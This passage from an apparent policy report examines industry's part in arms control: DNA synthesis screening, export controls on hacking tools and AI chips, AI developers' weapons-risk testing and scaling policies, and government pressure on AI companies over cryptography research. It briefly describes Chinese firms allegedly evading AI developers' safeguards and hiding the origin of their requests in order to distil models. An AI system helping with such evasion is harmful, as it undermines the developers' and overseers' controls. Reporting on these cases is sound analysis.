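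Other governments are moving in the same direction at different speeds. The table's information on foreign measures comes from Mehta and Hopkins and is current as of October 2026.

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy, November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Full effect in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to American customers | Before Congress |
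| UK guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled over genetic modification |

The EU proposal is the most ambitious. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 5 per cent of their annual global revenue. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders.

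### Objections to mandatory screening

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* notes that a national law might send customers abroad, since a foreign supplier that does not have to screen can charge less. The Senate bill partly addresses this by covering any supplier, American or foreign, that sells to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30 to 40 per cent of the world market, and think that rules for access to the American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Such rules would work best with large exporters, since a foreign supplier that sells only in its own country would have no reason to comply.

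Gronvall points out that screening does nothing about dangerous organisms that people obtain or modify without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

The companies asking for the law are also well placed to shape it, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. Large suppliers already have screening staff and software, so they could meet a mandate more easily than a new competitor could. Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention made the same complaint about large chemical companies in 1997.

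Hovde, Weathers and Franz argue in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that uniform standards would prevent regulatory capture and support innovation. Their argument has some basis. Small suppliers can use free screening software, including SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a tool from the non-profit group IBBIS. Public standards from NIST would also make it harder for established companies to shape the test to favour themselves. But small companies would still have to pay experts to review matches and staff to check customers, and these costs would be higher relative to their sales than for large companies.

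Hovde and colleagues also cite a British analysis that put the security benefits of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such ratio depends heavily on how likely a deliberate attack is and how many people it would harm, and nobody knows either with much confidence. There is a stronger argument that screening is cheap, because leading suppliers have paid for it voluntarily for more than 15 years.

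Enforcement is the weakest part of the American policy. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by the journal Science, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a heavy extra workload for university biosafety staff.

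A future president could also withdraw the policy, as President Trump did with the executive order behind the 2024 framework. A law would be harder to undo, but would not by itself fund testing. Suppliers cannot qualify under the November policy until NIST verifies the screening systems they use, so a staff shortage at NIST could delay the whole scheme.

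## Export controls on hacking software and AI chips

Governments designed most export controls for goods that a customs officer can stop at a border, such as the pumps and machine tools on nuclear control lists. Digital technology is harder to control this way because a security researcher can email a hacking tool abroad, and a company in Shanghai can rent AI chips in Malaysia without importing them.

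Governments have tried to control exports of both hacking software and AI chips, with different results for the companies. Security companies won changes to an international text on hacking tools, but only after 41 governments had agreed to it. American rules on chip exports have usually become binding before chipmakers could formally comment on them, yet the rules have changed direction several times since 2022.

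### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, now has 42 member states, which decide by consensus. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* traces concern about hacking tools to revelations in 2010 that oppressive governments were using digital surveillance technology. Several of the sellers were European companies. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to their control list, along with systems for monitoring internet traffic.

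The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *Uncertain Fate of Cybersecurity Export Rule Following Congressional Inquiry*, describes intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's defences, and can extract data or change how a program runs. The control covered the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The owner of an infected phone could therefore take it abroad without a licence, but a company selling a spyware platform to a foreign police force would need one.

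However, people who defend computers use similar tools. Many companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. The testers' software also has to get past the network's defences.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, proposed a rule to apply the control. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) confirmed that the control covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on exploiting weaknesses. Exports to every country except Canada would need a licence. BIS could demand a product's source code, and would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

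A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to show the company how an attacker could use it. Discussing this with a foreign colleague in the same office might also have required a licence, because American law treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national as an export. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* describes the resulting opposition as fierce.

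Seventeen months after the United States had agreed to the international text, BIS admitted that it still did not know how the rule would affect business. It asked companies how many more licence applications they would have to submit and whether the rule would harm their legitimate research.

### Almost 300 comments and a second negotiation

BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many objected that the wording covered more than governments had intended, that licensing would burden legitimate business, or that the control on technical knowledge could cripple defensive research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording was still vague despite its published clarifications. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the security company Symantec said the rule "would severely damage legitimate vulnerability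 research and security testing worldwide". When that report appeared, ten days after comments closed, the Commerce Department was already signalling that it would withdraw the proposal.

Members of Congress also objected. BIS could have tried to write a narrower American rule, but much of the problem lay in the Wassenaar text, so the United States went back to the other members. The first attempt failed in 2016, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware US Finally Enacts Intrusion Software Rule*. In December 2017 the members published three important changes:

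- The control on hardware and software now referred to "command and control", to focus it on tools that people can use maliciously.
- The control on technical knowledge no longer applied to information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- Products that only provide basic software updates were exempt.

The researcher in Texas could now explain the flaw to the German company without a licence.

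BIS issued its own rule in October 2021 and added an exemption, License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports). It lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without a licence, but restricts sales to governments and other customers in certain countries. An exporter cannot use the exemption if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. Whether an export needs a licence therefore depends on what the exporter knows about its customer as well as on the product.

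Companies did not get everything they wanted. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exemption depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that few exporters would find it useful. BIS disagreed and expected the whole rule to have minimal impact. It then postponed the planned start date of 19 January 2022 in a second notice, also titled *Information Security Controls* (2022).

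The main harm from consulting companies so late was delay. The American rule came nearly eight years after the Wassenaar decision. Until then, the United States did not apply a control it had supported, although its encryption rules already covered many of the same products. Changing the text also required the consent of every other member. The chemical weapons negotiators had avoided some of this trouble by testing draft inspection rules in working plants. A few weeks with a penetration-testing company might have done the same for the Wassenaar text, because the objections concerned such companies' everyday work. Officials might still have missed some problems, since many companies probably took notice only when an American licence requirement appeared.

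### How the chip controls measure performance

The United States imposed its main controls on AI chips outside Wassenaar. Consensus has become harder to reach there since 2022, when Russia began blocking more proposals for new controls. The Netherlands reportedly held back a proposal on chipmaking equipment because it was unlikely to succeed.

BIS issued the first chip controls on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse one. The rule's main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

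**TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed**

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, scores slightly less. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, but the control applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, because training a large AI model requires thousands of chips working together.

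Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a measure of a chip's processing power relative to its area. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. A company can thus reduce the effect of a published threshold by redesigning its product, without persuading officials to change the threshold.

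To close a simple way around the rules, BIS has also required exporters since November 2023 to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026 because its decision not to enforce a different rule had caused confusion.

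### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration issued the other rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. It would have extended licensing worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled some model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. Companies had until 15 May to comment, the same day most of the requirements were due to begin, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

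The administration changed its mind about the H20 even faster. It halted exports to China in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them (Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)).

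BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers each application to export an H200 or a similar chip from the United States to China on its merits. The main conditions are:

- **Performance:** the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog.
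- **Supply:** the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that there is a 50 per cent cap on volume.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States must check the chip's performance and security.
- **Customers:** the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and there must be safeguards on remote access.

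The testing condition also helps the government collect revenue, because chips made abroad incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. BIS still normally refuses licences for more powerful chips. It also normally refuses licences for H200s shipped to China from a third country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

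### The remote access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent them in another country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict this, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The administration acted first through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

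An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. A data centre in Malaysia could rent 500 H200s to a Chinese company without crossing that threshold. Two linked centres renting out 400 each would exceed it, because BIS adds their chips together.

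Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS considers less dangerous.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

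BIS did not write the rule, which its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen this happen before. Companies' relationships with BIS would have been less useful than usual.

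*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had American approval.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. The company announced stricter checks on 30 November, the day before he was due to begin a series of congressional hearings. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips will have to verify their users' identities and locations. The German pump maker Leybold also tightened its controls after a scandal, and it went on to refuse profitable orders. Nvidia has not yet shown how it will treat customers who fail its new checks.

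### How much did lobbying achieve?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls hurt American companies and help their Chinese competitors. In Taipei in May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Castellano (2026) makes a similar case to investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* and names Huawei and Cambricon among the companies that stand to gain.

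Supporters of stricter controls reply that buyers evade the existing ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. If the estimate is roughly right, sellers' checks on their customers have failed on a large scale. That would also weaken the argument that the controls themselves have been tried and don't work.

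The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule is the most plausible example of successful lobbying. Morrison Foerster says the Trump administration dropped the rule "amid protests from industry", but American allies were also protesting, and new presidents often discard rules issued late in a predecessor's term. Companies may have changed the outcome or merely supported a decision the administration would have made anyway.

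The H200 decision is harder to explain. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales to China would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's argument. However, the decision also followed a summit between President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and gave the US government a quarter of the proceeds, so either diplomacy or revenue could also explain it. Nvidia also had to accept conditions it had little reason to want, such as the cap on volume.

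The November rule went against Nvidia's commercial interests. Its exemption for American-owned companies helps large American cloud providers, but that alone is not evidence of lobbying, since officials could have exempted those companies because they trusted them more.

Industry influence is much easier to trace in the intrusion software case than in the chip case. The comments went into a public docket, and BIS stated in writing that it had returned to Wassenaar because of them and criticism from Congress and others. Chipmakers have had fewer opportunities to influence rules this way because BIS has issued most of its major chip controls as interim final rules, which become binding while the government is still collecting comments.

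| Measure | When companies could formally comment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | After the 2013 international text, but before any American rule | Narrower text in 2017, American rule in 2021 |
| First chip controls, 2022 | After BIS issued the rule | Tighter controls in 2023 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Until most duties were due to begin | BIS never enforced it |
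| H200 rule, January 2026 | No comment period before it took effect | Nvidia stopped sales to China in November |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | For 60 days after it took effect | Comments close on 19 January 2027 |

American law does not require BIS to consult the public on these rules, because they count as foreign and military affairs. BIS also has a practical reason to move quickly, since customers who knew that a chip control was coming could stockpile chips. But secrecy before publication makes drafting mistakes more likely, and it favours companies with private access to officials over those that rely on public comments. Morrison Foerster has advised its clients to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres. Companies could have helped to settle these details before the rule took effect.

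### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Chip controls are meant to slow Chinese AI developers by limiting their computing power. The developers can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

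The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they allege that the six companies broke the American developers' terms of use and evaded their safeguards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly sent millions of requests to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They used shared subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to hide where the requests came from.

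AI developers stood to gain from the government's help, since distillation lets a competitor benefit from their research at a fraction of the cost. They probably supplied some of the evidence, because their records would show much of the suspicious activity. Their interests matched the government's on distillation, whereas Nvidia could earn more by selling chips that the government wanted to restrict.

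Shared interests do not make the evidence reliable, and one claim in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1. The discrepancy does not disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason for someone other than the developers and the agencies to examine the underlying records.

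The advisory has no legal force. It recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their usage limits, and share what they find with other developers and cloud companies. AI developers compete with one another, so they may be as reluctant to share this information as makers of dual-use nuclear equipment were.

The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. Developers would need to identify suspects accurately, because an honest customer flagged by mistake could get worse answers without knowing it.

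## What AI developers do now about weapons risks

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test whether their own models can help users with weapons, decide what the results mean and choose the safeguards. A few laws now require them to publish how they do this, but no treaty subjects them to inspection. In 2026, American security agencies also became directly involved in some of the developers' research, mostly through private requests.

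### Testing for weapons knowledge

Developers try to measure "uplift", meaning how much closer someone could get to a weapon with a model's help than without it. The quickest method is to ask the model hard questions about laboratory work. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model posed little risk. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, since someone with correct answers about a pathogen may still fail to grow it.

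Laboratory trials come closer to showing whether AI models would help a novice make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about later ones. Anthropic, which has supported an extensive laboratory trial, found that stronger models are already available by the time such studies finish.

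An AI company cannot easily test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge on its own, because governments classify much of the information that separates a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations about nuclear topics, which Anthropic said was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. With Silex laser enrichment, nobody had required the company and the government to combine their knowledge in this way.

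### Thresholds and safeguards

The main developers have rules that require stricter safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

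At the lower threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions, which a vaccine laboratory might need. Like a chemical supplier's know-your-customer checks, these exemptions depend on knowing who the user is. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights against theft.

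The plans for the higher threshold are less convincing. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model at this threshold be able to show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or defeat its safeguards. This would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. But for its own models, Anthropic promises only to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

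Other companies have similar systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets a "High" threshold for models that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and a "Critical" one for models that could help experts create dangerous new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sets earlier alert levels, so that staff can respond before a model reaches the critical level.

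These thresholds are much harder to apply than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A plant can measure whether it makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, but Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Companies have often responded by applying stricter safeguards when they were not certain that a model required them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same that July for its ChatGPT agent.

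Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold in the model's system card, the safety document the company published with it in September 2026. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for these thresholds would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

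A developer may still release a model that reaches a risk threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that the company would soon release it broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so each had a commercial reason to release new models and a reason to look careful.

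### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited the ambiguity of its tests, an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it likewise cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

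Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to follow some of the industry-wide recommendations if it is confident that its competitors are following them too. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it issues a risk report, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. In February its models did not require that review, though the company was piloting it.

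Critics saw this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund took the company's reasoning more seriously in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They argued that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and that it had so far done less than its own reasoning required.

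The argument about competition is sound but incomplete. The leading DNA suppliers face the same problem, and they have continued to screen orders while asking for a law. But screening costs them little, while an AI developer that paused for long could lose its place in the market. The old promise was therefore likely to be least reliable when it was most needed. Still, removing it took away a public standard that employees, customers and governments could have held the company to.

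### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write their own frameworks, but the law requires them to follow what they publish. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office.

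The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that signatories must assess. Signatories also send a safety report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act will add duties similar to California's when it takes effect in 2027.

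None of these three laws prescribes which weapons tests a developer must use or what result should prevent a release. In the United States, companies also decide whether to let outside evaluators see a model before release and how much of their weapons testing to publish. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that none of the laws specifically addresses the weapons tests that companies run, but this is too strong, given the European code.

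### The OPCW and AI companies

The OPCW, the international body with the most experience of inspecting a dual-use industry, has started to examine AI. In October 2024 it held a conference with Morocco in Rabat on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with 190 participants from governments, universities, the chemical industry and other organisations. It then set up a temporary group of 15 experts, some from technology and chemical companies, which worked throughout 2025.

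The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March and warns that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It also raises concerns about automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely. A weapons programme that used them would need fewer skilled chemists on site and might show fewer signs that inspectors and intelligence services usually look for.

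The report makes 16 recommendations, all of them addressed to the OPCW or its member states. Several would bring the organisation into closer contact with companies:

- It should engage systematically with the leading developers of automated laboratories.
- It should keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check.
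- It should warn those companies about the risks of misuse and encourage them to manage their products actively.
- It should build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

The list of vendors may be the most useful of these. Large AI developers already employ specialists in weapons risks, but a small firm that sells chemistry software may never have thought about the convention, just as makers of pumps and valves often didn't see themselves as nuclear suppliers.

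Another recommendation is that the OPCW draw up a list of signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform. The companies that run the platforms hold the query records, so an authority would need their cooperation, or a national law, to see them.

The OPCW cannot order a company to provide such records. Sofi points out that it also cannot make a developer in San Francisco submit its test results or consult the OPCW before releasing a model. The convention's declaration rules are based on quantities of chemicals, so a company that supplies only software has nothing to declare. Member states could impose such duties through their own laws, but the expert group did not recommend this.

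### The NSA's request on cryptography

American officials have influenced AI developers more than the OPCW has, at least on subjects that affect the government's own secrets. The clearest case is cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Governments have long treated it as a dual-use technology, and in the 1990s the United States tried and failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

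Until recently, AI companies published research on the subject openly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked only against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps to protect American ones, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

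Sources differ on how far the companies complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said all three companies had paused. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had stopped. Anthropic did publish theoretical research on another form of encryption days before the government's first public warning.

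That warning came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance did not say anyone had broken the older methods.

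Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not mention a pause.

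The NSA has since shared proposed rules with the companies, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The government's case rests partly on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Foreign intelligence services are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, so a stolen method could expose years of old secrets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the government should decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

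Opponents think a pause would mainly hold back defenders. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. Clearances would also shut out many of the companies' foreign researchers unless they got exemptions.

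A short delay for one finding is easier to justify than a lasting restriction on a whole field. The delay gives people time to replace weak encryption, and both companies now plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A lasting restriction would work only if foreign developers stayed behind.

The request also shows how informally the government can influence these companies. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls this "like a secret regulatory regime" and largely approves. Nobody has published the rules for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat every developer alike. A company refused an export licence at least knows which rule the government applied.

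### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the cryptography case the government wanted a company to limit its work, but in a separate dispute Anthropic sought assurances from the government that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

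Courts have disagreed about whether the government may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

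The government has good reason to worry that a supplier could change how a model behaves during a war, when the army depends on it. But developers also use that ability to correct faults and block weapons-related requests, so the court's reasoning could count an ordinary safeguard against a supplier. Anthropic's position has a weakness too, because it would let a private company set limits on military policy that voters had not chosen. Anthropic's supporters can answer that a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms.

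The German pump maker Leybold faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when it refused sales that its government allowed. It lost the orders, but the government did not label it a security risk. An AI developer that wants government contracts now has reason to hesitate to set conditions on military use.

### Private arms control

Sofi accuses AI companies of building their own arms control system, accountable to no one else. He cites Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with at least five years' experience in defence against such weapons. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. In his view, these employees do the work of international verification officers but answer to a chief executive who can overrule or dismiss them.

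Comparing these employees to verification officers overstates their independence, because they check their own employer's product, while OPCW inspectors check other people's factories. They are more like the staff of Leybold's export control office, whose authority came from their own company's board.

Companies can reply that they do this work because no one else can. They understand their models best, and their researchers found the cryptographic weaknesses before the government announced them. Governments have also been slow. Anthropic complained in February that federal discussions of safety had made little progress. Developers have asked for some binding rules, including the June 2026 call for compulsory DNA screening, and several of their leaders support wider legislation.

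This is a good argument for giving companies a large part in the testing, but a poor one for letting them decide alone whether the results are acceptable, because they earn money from releasing the model. Chemical companies also understood their plants better than any diplomat, and they used that knowledge to help design inspections that others would carry out. The excuse that governments are slow has also weakened since Sofi wrote in April, because American officials acted within months when AI threatened encryption. However, their involvement makes the companies answerable to one intelligence agency rather than to the public or other countries.

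Outside evaluators such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, could provide some of the missing accountability, but they largely depend on what developers choose to show them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can talk to outside evaluators.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three later wrote that they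 feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without the investigation's findings. A developer needs to protect its secrets, and an employee could breach a reasonable policy while trying to help an evaluator. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. At a chemical plant, by contrast, the convention and national law determine most of what inspectors may see.

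## Why industry's role differed between the regimes

People call companies' role "limited" in both nuclear and biological arms control, but they mean different things. Nuclear companies in countries without nuclear weapons are closely inspected but had almost no say in the rules. American biotechnology companies had a voice in Washington but face no international inspection. Chemical companies had a voice and are also inspected.

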